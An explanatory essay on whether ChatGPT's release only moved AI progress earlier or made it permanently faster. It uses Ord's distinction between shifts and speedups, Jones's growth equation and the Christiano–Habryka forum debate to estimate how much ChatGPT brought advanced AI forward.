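# How investment and hiring after an early AI advance can speed up the whole field

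## Moving progress earlier and making it faster

OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Over the following years, investors put far more money into AI, companies bought far more computing power for it, more people went to work on it, and AI systems became much more capable. ChatGPT may have made the whole field faster, in which case AI pulls further ahead of its old schedule each year. The same facts also fit a more modest account, in which something like ChatGPT was coming anyway, money and people would have followed it whenever it came, and OpenAI's release only started the rush sooner. In that case, the field made a one-time gain of some months.

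The same doubt applies to any advance that becomes public early and makes investors, firms and workers respond. Such an event is a trigger, and the rise in money, staff and computing power that follows it is the input response. Few people dispute that the input response to ChatGPT was large, but its effect on the dates of later advances is much harder to determine.

### Shifts and speedups

In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord separates the two outcomes using a curve of how well humanity is doing at each moment. An advancement moves the future part of the curve earlier by a fixed amount of time. A speed-up compresses it towards the present by a constant factor, so that society achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. The same distinction applies to AI if the curve represents the ability of the best systems.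 "Shift" is a plainer word for an advancement, and harder to confuse with an advance in the laboratory.

Let C(t) be the capability the field would have reached t years after some starting date without an early advance. A shift of L years changes this to C(t + L), and a speedup by a factor g, with g greater than 1, changes it to C(g × t). Suppose an early advance comes at the start of 2024, and three later milestones would otherwise have arrived at the start of 2028, 2032 and 2036. A speedup by a third would shorten each four-year gap to three years.

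| | Milestone 1 | Milestone 2 | Milestone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early advance | 2028 | 2032 | 2036 |
| Shift of one year | 2027 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Speedup by a third | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 |

The lead is how much earlier a milestone arrives than it otherwise would have. The shift gives a lead of one year at every milestone, while the speedup gives one year at the first, two at the second and three at the third. Milestone 1 falls in 2027 in both cases, so it isn't possible to distinguish the shift from the speedup by that milestone alone.

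As Ord acknowledges in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, real changes are messier than an overnight jump to where the field would have been a year later. He describes a burst of faster progress followed by a return to the usual pace, and expects the year gained to last after the burst ends. But he cautions that if only some areas move ahead, the others may hold them back. In AI, for example, a shortage of power stations could limit the gains from better algorithms. Ord also allows that a temporary acceleration could end in a permanently higher speed.

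### Would it have happened anyway?

Ord raises an objection to his own idea of a speed-up. He argues that if a speed-up is possible at all, it is probably overdetermined: so many things push towards it that one or another would have brought it about. In that case, comparing the world with a world that never speeds up would greatly overstate the effect of causing the speed-up, because the second world was never possible. Whoever causes the speed-up now has only changed its date, so their effect is a shift.

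Ord's examples suggest a rough test of whether a change was bound to come, which is whether it happened more than once. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only made it come earlier. Scholars still disagree about whether the industrial revolution would have happened if it had not started as it did. The phonetic alphabet arose only once, and it may mainly have sped up everything that followed. These examples support little more than Ord's conclusion that speedups which would not otherwise have happened "may be possible".

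The objection depends on which comparison one makes. Ord defines both of his changes against the default path, so telling a shift from a speedup requires comparing what happened after the trigger with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in those same years had the trigger come later or not at all. This is harder than comparing the years before and after the trigger, which takes only a good record of the field. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so one has to argue for it or model it.

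Suppose that the pace of AI progress doubled when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and that without ChatGPT another company's chatbot would have doubled it in November 2023. A chart of capability would then show a permanent rise in slope at ChatGPT's release. But both paths run at the doubled pace from late 2023 on, so the field stays only half a year ahead of where it would have been. ChatGPT moved progress earlier but did not cause a lasting speedup. A lasting speedup can also be invisible on the chart. If progress was about to slow down, extra money might only hold it steady, and the slope would not change even though the field's lead over the counterfactual grew every year.

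The technology behind ChatGPT looks more like farming than like the alphabet. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a free research preview and traced it to a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Google seems to have had a chatbot too. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人？* (2026), reports the recollection of Thibault Sottiaux, a former engineer at Google's laboratory DeepMind who now works for OpenAI, that DeepMind built a similar product called LMChat a year before ChatGPT and shelved it for fear of competing with Google's search engine. Jeff Dean of Google agrees that the company had a chatbot but gives a different reason, that the company did not think it was better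 than search.

According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), OpenAI nearly dropped the project. Early testers did not know what to talk to the chatbot about, the company turned for a while to expert bots for particular professions, and it released ChatGPT almost as a last resort. If it had not, Google would still have been worried about its search business the next year. Some company would very likely have released a chatbot within a decade, but it is hard to say whether the wait would have been three months or two years. This wait, from the actual trigger to the one that would otherwise have had the same effect, is the brought-forward interval, or T.

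Ord's objection also depends on the later trigger having the same effect as ChatGPT, which does not follow from the trigger being inevitable. A string of cautious releases by large companies might have attracted money more gradually than ChatGPT did and led to a smaller industry. In that case, ChatGPT would have caused some of the speedup.

### How a visible advance feeds back into research

The inputs to AI research are researchers, computing power and the money that pays for both. Anthropic lists training data, computation and improved algorithms as the ingredients of better models. Researchers supply the algorithms, and money buys most of the computation. Computation costs more than staff. According to documents that Kahn saw, OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022, and $89 million on a staff of around 300. It expected revenue of under $30 million, so the work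 depended on outside money.

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Training the finished model is a small part of the research effort. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that gathers data on the field, estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of the models it released accounted for 9.6% of this. Most of the rest went on experiments and other research.

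Computing power requires capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for the hardware. The hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, are best placed to pay for this. They include Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and Microsoft, whose machines OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

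An early advance can raise these inputs through a series of steps, almost any of which can fail. People see a new capability, revise their expectations of AI, and invest. The firms that receive the money order chips and make job offers. After a delay, the chips and new staff are ready, research goes faster, and the next visible capability starts the process again.

Investors respond to an AI capability only once they see it. *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (Thompson, 2022) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had a million users within two years. ChatGPT had a million in five days and 100 million in two months. The sudden change was in the size of the audience, since the underlying model was already many months old. LMChat and the first Claude, which reached no audience, did not set off a rush of investment.

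Similarly, an early advance creates expectations only in people who did not already hold them. ChatGPT's reception surprised even OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had expected about a tenth of the excitement, and Google reportedly declared a "code red". ChatGPT's effect on Microsoft is less clear. In January 2023 Microsoft announced an investment of up to $10 billion in OpenAI, but it had already invested $3 billion, and OpenAI was already raising a large round when it released the chatbot. OpenAI would probably have received some of that money without ChatGPT's release.

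Some of the money also never reaches research. Kahn describes venture capital firms scrambling for OpenAI shares that its founders and employees were selling, and the money from such sales goes to the sellers instead of buying chips. When companies do spend money on chips or staff, both are in limited supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* credits ChatGPT with starting the investment boom and notes that the AI-related sales of the chipmaker Nvidia more than quadrupled in 2023. That growth could reflect customers paying more for each chip as well as buying more chips, and only the extra chips help research. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that a shortage of memory chips was limiting how fast AI could grow, and that something else would probably run short next.

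Then comes the wait. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long each source of computing power takes to come into use:

- renting chips takes almost no time;
- buying tens of thousands of them takes about half a year;
- building a data centre takes one to two years, and a very large one with its own power plant two to three;
- building an advanced chip factory takes four to five years.

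There are exceptions, such as the Colossus data centre, which xAI built in 122 days. For the large American sites that Epoch AI tracks through satellite images and permits, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. An investor who decided in January 2023 could thus have had rented chips working that month, a new data centre in 2024 or 2025, and chips from a new factory in 2027 at the earliest. Because the response to a single trigger is spread over about five years, a lack of growth in the first year is weak evidence about its total size. According to Epoch AI, investors also tend to commit in steps, looking at the returns on one round before they pay for the next. Longer building times therefore delay later investment decisions too.

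More computing power may still not speed up research, because a popular product also needs machines to run it. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion in 2024 on serving its models to users, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Hassabis spoke of having to balance serving against training. He also regretted that commercial pressure now keeps companies from publishing work they would once have shared. People at the leading laboratories tend to tell Albergotti that little is lost through secrecy, because staff often change employers and take the ideas with them. Hassabis disagrees, though he did not estimate the loss. If he is right, the rush that followed ChatGPT reduced the progress that came from open publication, while adding other sources of progress.

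The chain repeats only if its last step works and faster research produces another visible capability. A disappointing model can stop it, and so can towns that refuse to have data centres. The field's lead over where it would have been without the early advance can keep growing as long as each round brings in more money than would otherwise have come. If investors would have reached the same level of spending a year later without the advance, the lead stops growing at that point.

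### Releasing early or holding back

Whether an advance only moves later progress earlier or also makes it faster matters to a company with an unreleased system or a researcher with an unpublished result. They may worry that safety research and regulation need time. If later milestones all arrive six months earlier, everyone has six months less to prepare for them, but the gaps between milestones stay the same. If progress also speeds up, the gaps shrink, leaving less time to study each generation of systems before the next one arrives. The benefits of AI come a fixed time sooner in the first case and increasingly sooner in the second. Investors who respond to the company's advance also fund its rivals. Governments respond too. Semafor's *Two years ago, ChatGPT triggered an AI boom* (2024) found that regulators' scrutiny had grown along with the technology.

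Holding back an advance delays a rush of investment and hiring only until a competitor releases something similar. Anthropic generally does not publish research that makes models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress, and for the same reason it is careful about demonstrating what its best models can do. It chose not to release Claude in May 2022. If a release then would have set off the rush that ChatGPT set off in November, holding Claude back delayed the rush by about six months. But the release might have had no such effect, just as GPT-3's release did not. Nobody at Anthropic could have known in May whether a release would set off a rush, or how long OpenAI would wait.

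Anthropic began releasing Claude in 2023, saying that the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter feared that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that professed the most concern for safety, were speeding up both hype and progress by racing each other. A later critic, whose charges appear in *What could be more topical on the EAF* on the Effective Altruism Forum, says Anthropic's leaders let investors and staff believe the company would never push the frontier, then released models that did so by its own description, beginning with Claude 3 Opus.

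## When extra money and people change the pace of a field

A one-equation model of research is enough to separate the ways in which a rush of money and staff can affect a field:

dA/dt = k · R^λ · A^φ

Here A is the capability of the best systems, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is the amount of inputs, counted in chips and people rather than dollars. The constant k only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) is an elasticity, the percentage change in the rate of progress that follows a 1% change in inputs. If λ is 1, doubling the inputs doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, doubling them has a smaller effect because the extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is above zero, past discoveries make new ones easier, and if it is below zero, the easy discoveries have gone and each new one takes more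 work.

The equation's form comes from the economist Charles Jones, whose *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) proposed what economists now call semi-endogenous growth theory. In this theory, research produces growth, but the long-run rate depends on something outside the theory, such as population growth. If inputs grow at a steady rate n, capability eventually grows at the rate λn/(1 − φ). These are continuous rates, so inputs that rise by 20% a year have an n of ln(1.2), or about 0.18.

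The theory requires φ to be below 1. Earlier models set it at exactly 1, which implied that the economy would grow ever faster as the number of researchers grew. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, objected that American growth rates had shown no large and lasting changes. Computer chips are a well-documented example of ideas getting harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reports that each doubling eventually took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. He estimates φ at about 0.8 for chips and about −2 for the American economy as a whole.

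The evidence for AI is thinner. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. That would make λ/(1 − φ) about 1, so raising the growth rate of inputs would eventually raise the growth rate of efficiency by about the same amount. They call their calibration very rough, partly because AI companies do not publish how they divide their research spending.

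Jones was interested in incomes and did not work out leads in time. The formulas for leads below are new derivations from his equation. They start from one rearrangement, which is to divide both sides by A^φ and add up over time:

A^(1−φ) = constant + (1 − φ) · k · (total of R^λ over time)

Capability thus depends on the total research the field has done, and a milestone arrives when that total reaches a certain amount. The values of k and φ affect how large that amount is, but they do not affect the eventual lead when inputs follow a given path, because the lead depends only on how much sooner the field does the same amount of research.

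### An early advance with no new money

Suppose a laboratory stumbles on a discovery that puts the field a year ahead, but nobody invests or hires in response, so inputs keep growing at 20% a year. The discovery has saved the field a fixed amount of research, equal to what it would have done in that year. As the field grows, it can do that much research in less time, so the lead shrinks. With λ equal to 1, the lead falls from a year to five months after five years, and to two months after ten.

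In Ord's framework, a lead can last or decay. Jones's equation suggests that a lead normally decays in a growing field unless the inputs also arrive earlier. Once the lead is small, it halves every ln(2)/(λn) years, which is 3.8 years in this example. If inputs were growing by 70% a year, it would halve every 1.3 years.

### Feedback alone

Now suppose that inputs depend only on capability, because investors fund the field according to what the best systems can do. The speed of progress then depends only on the capability reached so far, so getting from one level to the next takes the same time whether the field starts in 2024 or 2025. If the field reaches one level a year early, it reaches all the later ones a year early as well, which makes the lead a shift.

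Cunningham and colleagues describe several loops in which better AI leads to still better AI. A more capable system earns its maker more money, which pays for more computing power, and it can also do some of the research itself. They estimate that the research loop alone would keep progress accelerating, with no growth in staff or computing power, if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI's single scale for model ability) made research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, each point has made research about 9% more productive, by a calculation that relies on generous estimates from a survey of Anthropic's engineers, although the gain seems to be rising.

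If the figure passed 15%, progress would accelerate by itself, but it would have done the same later without the early advance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds on the same growth theory and holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed, so better AI is the only source of growth in research. In that model, too, an early jump in capability would give a constant lead in time. The gap in capability on a given date could still become very large, because a six-month lead is worth more as progress gets faster.

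In practice, some inputs grow for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. Universities train more computer scientists, and chipmakers improve their products for other customers. The lead then fades, but only at the rate of this outside growth. If outside causes add 10% a year to inputs and feedback supplies the rest of the growth, a small lead takes about seven years to halve.

### More inputs, and inputs that grow faster

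ChatGPT revealed capability more than it raised it, so it is more natural to model such a trigger as a change in R that comes with no jump in A. The simplest version is a permanent increase in inputs by a factor m, after which they grow at the old rate n. The lead then settles at

ln(m)/n

A permanent increase in inputs eventually moves a field ahead by the time inputs would have taken to grow by the same factor anyway. If they were growing by 20% a year, a 50% increase puts them where they would have been 2.2 years later. Capability takes a while to catch up because it depends on all the research done so far. A milestone due two years after the increase arrives about seven months early, and one due after ten years arrives 1.8 years early. If inputs had been growing by 70% a year, the same increase would eventually move the field ahead by only nine months, so a fast-growing field is harder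 to speed up.

Jones calls this kind of change a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect. In his *Growth and Ideas*, moving a larger share of people into research makes an economy permanently richer but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. But level effects can look like faster growth for a very long time. Jones attributes about 80% of American growth per person since 1950 to level effects, including more schooling and a larger share of people in research. In his model of the whole economy, 2% growth takes about 14 years to fall halfway to a long-run rate of 1%.

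AI should settle much faster, because its inputs grow faster. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use Jones's equation with computing power as the research input and find a corresponding half-life of months. They also let computing power improve AI models directly, through larger training runs. Adding this direct effect to the model here makes part of the lead arrive sooner but does not change where the lead settles.

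A true speedup requires a permanent rise in the growth rate of inputs, from n to n′, that would never have happened otherwise. Progress eventually runs n′/n times as fast. If growth in inputs goes from 20% to 70% a year, the ratio of the continuous rates is 2.9, and progress that would have taken a year takes about four months. The field's lead over where it would have been keeps growing as long as the difference in growth rates lasts.

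Whitfill and colleagues study the reverse, when computing power grows more slowly. They measure an AI system by its time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, counted in the time a human would need. In their model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon. They applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, which imply slower growth in computing power from about 2028. Systems that complete month-long tasks 50% of the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and systems that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than without the slowdown. The second delay is longer because more of the wait falls in the period of slower growth.

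Whitfill and colleagues present suggestive evidence that capability responds regularly to computing power, though they do not consider it decisive. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and found that time horizon rose with training compute at a similar, roughly constant elasticity in both. The relationship flattened somewhat among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that computing power, rather than the supply of researchers, limits progress.

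### The same boom, six months sooner

Ord's objection that a speedup may have been coming anyway can now be put into numbers. Suppose that growth in inputs rises from n to n′ at the trigger, and that without it the same rise would have come after a wait of T, the brought-forward interval. From then on, inputs grow at n′ on both paths, but the early boom has left the field with e^((n′−n)T) times the inputs it would otherwise have had. This is a permanent increase in a field growing at n′, so the formula ln(m)/n applies with n′ in place of n. The lead settles at

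T(1 − n/n′)

In an illustrative case, a spending boom starts six months earlier than it otherwise would and raises annual spending growth from 20% to 70%, with constant prices. These figures are not estimates for ChatGPT. By the time the later boom would have begun, inputs are 19% higher than they would have been without the early start. From then on, the early path stays ahead by 6 × (1 − 0.182/0.531), or about 3.9 months, where 0.182 and 0.531 are the natural logs of 1.2 and 1.7.

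The lead is shorter than the wait because the trigger brings forward the boom but not the ordinary growth before it. A boom that began six months later would have started from a larger field, because the field would have kept growing at 20% a year until then. The lead would equal the full six months only if inputs had not been growing before the boom. If they had already been growing at 60%, the lead would be less than a month.

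The table compares this lead with the lead if the boom would never have happened without the trigger, assuming that λ is 1 and that inputs had grown at 20% for a long time.

| Milestone otherwise due | Lead if the boom would never have come | Lead if it would have come six months later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year after the trigger | 1.6 months | 1.2 months |
| 2 years after | 5.4 months | 2.3 months |
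| 5 years after | 1 year 10 months | 3.6 months |
| 10 years after | 4 years 9 months | 3.9 months |

The two leads are nearly the same for the first year, and both keep growing for several years. Someone who measured the lead at one and two years could easily take its growth for a speedup.

A chart of the field before and after the trigger isn't enough to work out the lead either. Suppose spending grew by 20% a year until the trigger and by 70% a year afterwards. If λ/(1 − φ) is 1, growth in capability also climbs from 20% towards 70% a year, reaching about 38% after two years and 60% after five. Without the early trigger, the same acceleration would have come half a year later. The change in slope measures n′/n, but the lead also depends on T, which the chart doesn't show.

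### Gaining more than the wait

The result that the lead stays below T assumes that the later boom would have been as large as the actual one. Suppose instead that the early boom brings in firms and investors who would never have come otherwise, and they permanently raise inputs by a further factor m. The lead then settles at T(1 − n/n′) + ln(m)/n′. It exceeds T if m is greater than e^(nT), the factor by which inputs would have grown during the wait without a boom.

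This threshold is low. In the six-month example, a lasting addition to inputs of just under 10% is enough, and an addition of 50% would produce a lead of 13 months, more than twice the wait. But if an early, immature product disappointed investors and left inputs permanently 16% lower than a later and better product would have, the lead would gradually shrink to zero.

The later boom might also have been slower instead of smaller. If it would have raised growth to 60% a year and the actual boom raised it to 70%, the lead would eventually grow by about 1.4 months for every year of progress on the slower path. That is a real speedup, but it would account for only a small part of the acceleration on the chart.

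New entrants affect the pace of the field only if they increase its total inputs. A company that starts after the trigger and hires from existing laboratories does not increase the number of researchers, although it may raise their pay. A company that persuades chipmakers to build another factory, or draws physicists into AI, does increase inputs. Even then, the company matters only if the later trigger would not have produced it.

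Rivalry could also have a lasting effect, because firms may keep spending heavily as long as their rivals do, or keep spending little if none wants to move first. A surprise from a small competitor might push them into a spending race that a gradual series of releases would have avoided. This is plausible, but it is hard to show that a later surprise would not have started the same race.

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) formally models a boom that moves an economy into a different lasting state. In the model, the economy can settle with a low or a high stock of capital, and both outcomes are consistent with rational investors. Temporary optimism about AI raises share prices and funds investment. If the optimism lasts until the capital stock passes a threshold, the economy can continue to the high state without it. A correction before the threshold returns the economy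 to the low state, while a later one lowers share prices but leaves the capital in place.

Caballero's model describes the capital of a whole economy, so applying it to AI research takes an extra step. If a boom permanently doubled the field's inputs and they otherwise kept growing at 20% a year, the lead would settle at 3.8 years, even if another trigger would have come soon. This requires that the later trigger would have failed where the early one succeeded. For example, interest rates might have been higher by then, and investors might have given up before the field reached the threshold. If both triggers would have succeeded, the early boom only brought the field to the high state sooner.

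### What weakens the response

Construction delays postpone the lead more than they reduce it. If data centres take two years to build after either trigger, both research booms start two years late, and the early one keeps the same lead. The lead does shrink if the field runs into a limit that is the same on both paths at any given date. For example, a power grid that expands on a fixed schedule could hold computing power to the same level on both. The early path would then be ahead only by the extra research already done, and that advantage would matter less as the field grew.

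Local opposition can impose such a limit too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by *The Economist* of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled because of such opposition in the first three months of 2026. The size of the economy is another limit. Spending that grows by 70% a year becomes about 200 times as large in ten years. No field can keep up such growth permanently, so a speedup that depends on it must eventually end.

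When input prices rise, spending grows faster than the inputs themselves. Cunningham and colleagues propose subtracting the growth in input prices from the growth in spending, but no ready-made price index suits AI, where computing gets cheaper but wages do not. If the boom in the six-month example pushed prices up by 10% a year throughout, the lead would be 3.5 months instead of 3.9.

Falling prices can also shorten the lead. Suppose each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, both before and during the boom. Inputs then grow faster in both periods, but the boom adds no more to their growth rate than it did with constant prices. The lead falls to 2.6 months because, at the faster pre-boom growth rate, the field would have needed less time to gain the same extra inputs without the boom.

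Diminishing returns affect how quickly the lead appears more than how large it eventually becomes. If λ is below 1, the boom's extra researchers add less than proportionally to progress, but so would researchers who joined through ordinary growth, so the exponent cancels out of both lead formulas. A low λ does delay the lead. In the six-month example, the remaining gap takes about 2.6 years to halve when λ is 0.5, instead of 1.3.

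The cancellation fails if people hired in a rush are less useful than the same number hired gradually, which seems likely when experienced staff have to train them. It also fails if extra computing power goes into making models larger instead of testing more ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider the possibility that useful experiments must be run at close to the size of the best current models. The number of experiments a company can run then depends on its research computing divided by the computing needed to train one such model. If a boom doubles both, the company can run no more experiments than before. Better algorithms do not help, because they make the experiments and the leading models more efficient by the same proportion. The larger models would still be more capable, but the boom would speed up the search for new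 algorithms only by bringing in more researchers.

A bust can undo most of the lead if it returns inputs to the path they would have followed without the boom. The field keeps what it has learned, but with inputs growing by 20% a year again, a small lead halves every 3.8 years. If the bust scares investors away for longer, the lead could become a delay once the field has lost more research than it gained during the boom. Much depends on what survives, since a data centre sold in a bankruptcy can keep running experiments, but researchers who leave the field may not come back.

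## Estimates from informed judgement and from simulation models

By early 2023, people who worked on AI were already arguing about how much sooner advanced systems would arrive because of ChatGPT. The most detailed exchange was in the comments on a post by Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the methods behind the chatbot. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Christiano thought RLHF had made little commercial difference so far, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

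Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's success. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, with an effect equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research.

### Ten billion dollars

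Christiano replied that ChatGPT made such an impression because most people had underestimated what language models could already do. He thought something would have corrected them sooner or later, probably GPT-4 if ChatGPT had not. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. Christiano accepted that one might call the release of ChatGPT a destructive decision, but he did not accept that it had caused $10 billion of investment that would otherwise never have happened. He suggested asking how much investment the release had brought forward, and by how long.

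He also thought that Habryka's method would assign far too much credit in total. Other factors had affected investment in AI too, including OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to fund it, Google's early decision not to scale up its language models aggressively, and the surprising effectiveness of transformers, the design behind modern language models. If each of these gets as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total could exceed all the variation in investment to be explained.

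Christiano then asked Habryka how much the world would invest in AI in 2023. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion. He thought about $100 billion would go to start-ups and other new organisations, and companies such as Google and Microsoft would spend most of the rest internally. He guessed that the total could vary by half from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on how well products did. Product performance would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product of recent years.

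This settled much of the dispute, because Christiano had been using a narrower definition of AI investment. He was willing to agree that ChatGPT had raised a total that large by 2% to 5%. He also argued in Habryka's favour that many causes could each be as large as the one Habryka claimed, because the variances of independent causes add up while their effects mostly cancel out. If a hundred such causes each move investment up or down by $10 billion, together they typically move it by about $100 billion instead of $1,000 billion.

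Another commenter doubted the total, reasoning that if four large companies each invested $50 billion and spent a third of it on salaries of $300,000, each would have to employ about 55,000 people on AI, when their whole workforces numbered 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter thought $50 billion between them was more likely. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $150 billion in 2023, including Amazon's warehouses. That figure leaves out most research salaries, but it makes the top of Habryka's range look too high. A smaller total would strengthen his case, because if the world invested only $100 billion in AI, an extra $10 billion would be a rise of about 10%.

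### From dollars to weeks

Christiano estimated that a 2% to 5% rise in total investment would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI) by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. He estimated that the release as a whole would bring AGI forward by one to four weeks.

For a permanent rise, the formula ln(m)/n gives these eventual leads:

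| Permanent rise in inputs | Lead if inputs grow by 50% a year | Lead if inputs triple every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5 weeks | 0.9 weeks |
| 5% | 6.3 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| 6% | 7.5 weeks | 2.8 weeks |
| 25% | 29 weeks | 11 weeks |

With growth of 50% a year, Christiano's 2% to 5% rise in investment across the industry would put the field about 2.5 to 6 weeks ahead, roughly three times his answer. His answer fits if inputs were tripling every year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for AI research, but industry-wide investment was surely growing more slowly. He was closer for near-term milestones, since a lead takes time to build up. At 50% growth, a milestone due two years after the rise would come only 1.4 to 3.4 weeks early. He was also about right on a rise that lasts one year. An extra 5% for a year puts the field about two weeks ahead at the end of that year, and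 less than one week ahead two years later.

Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications did a tenth as much to bring AGI closer as a dollar spent on all-out AGI research, and he expected a good part of the money that ChatGPT attracted to go to AGI research. He therefore counted that money at three to five times its face value, which turns a rise of 2% to 5% into 6% to 25%. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly changed the race between companies. At 50% annual growth, the weighting alone gives 7.5 to 29 weeks, so his range is reasonable given his assumptions.

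But if money aimed directly at AGI counts for most, the formula should use that money's growth rate, and spending at the leading laboratories was rising much faster than spending on AI in general. If that spending was tripling every year, the same 6% to 25% gives only 3 to 11 weeks. Someone who accepts Habryka's weighting should therefore end up closer to Christiano's estimate than Habryka did.

All these figures assume that the $10 billion would never have come without ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have attracted the same amount, then ChatGPT raised inputs by 2% to 5% for only 15 weeks, which adds between two and five days' worth of research. Christiano's argument about GPT-4, taken at full strength, therefore implies a smaller effect than his own estimate of one to four weeks. But he also expected ChatGPT to have other accelerating effects, and he thought the number of people entering the field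 might matter more than the money.

GPT-4 might not have had the same effect as ChatGPT. Developers had been able to use OpenAI's earlier models for a long time without starting a rush. One commenter attributed most of the excitement to ChatGPT being free and easy to use. If so, GPT-4 might have needed a similar chat window to have the same impact. Another commenter had tried an earlier OpenAI model in small Turing tests, found its dialogue unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. If that was the usual experience, the improvement in the model mattered more, and GPT-4, which was better still, would have been a good substitute.

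Habryka did not think ChatGPT was inevitable, because only OpenAI and Anthropic had set up their own RLHF processes. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, soon provided some evidence for his view. It behaved so badly that Habryka called it economically unviable, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, because older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. Even if Habryka was right about RLHF, Anthropic already had a chatbot. He left Anthropic out because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. That is a good reason when asking who deserves credit for RLHF, but it does not affect how soon a rival could have released a product.

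A fixed sum of $10 billion may also be the wrong way to describe the response. If ChatGPT started a boom in which spending grew at a faster annual rate, the lead depends on T, the length of time by which the boom was brought forward. If GPT-4 would otherwise have started it, T is three and a half months, and at the growth rates in the earlier example (20% a year before the trigger and 70% after it) the lead settles at about ten weeks. Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks would correspond to a T of roughly 12 to 24 weeks, so his estimate is believable if GPT-4, or some other product a few months later, would have started the boom anyway. A lead of a year or more would need a much longer wait for a substitute, or money that no later product would have attracted.

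The true figure would be smaller if the $10 billion came partly out of other AI projects, or if it mostly raised the price of chips and staff. It would be larger if rivalry between Google and Microsoft permanently increased how much both were willing to spend. Habryka worried that the same rivalry would make AI harder to regulate. Another participant answered that large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors, and that a burst of alarming products might increase public support for regulation.

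### Does a release N months early bring everything forward by N months?

A few months later, a similar dispute arose under another forum post, whose author hoped that a successful and careful AI company could reduce the risks from AI. One commenter thought such a company would mainly add to the race, and guessed that over the previous nine months Anthropic's existence had shortened the time to transformative AI by three to five months. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Most of the estimate rested on the belief that OpenAI would have released ChatGPT and GPT-4 later without Anthropic as a rival.

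The post's author called it a big leap to conclude that transformative AI would arrive N months early because a product came out N months early. The commenter replied that N months was, if anything, a lower bound. An early release brings forward investment, new talent and demand for computing power. AI then helps to improve AI, so the gain should compound.

The author answered that nearly all these things would have happened before transformative AI anyway, since other releases and demonstrations would have excited investors. If they all happen three months sooner, it is hard to see how transformative AI could arrive more than three months sooner.

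The lead formula supports the author. If Anthropic's existence made ChatGPT appear three months early, then the boom started at most three months early (T), because ChatGPT would have started it by then anyway. T is shorter if something else would have started the boom first. If a later boom would have been just as large, the lead is always less than T. With T at three months, and growth of 20% before the boom and 70% after, the lead would be about two months. Compounding does not change this, since a later boom would have gone through the same feedback.

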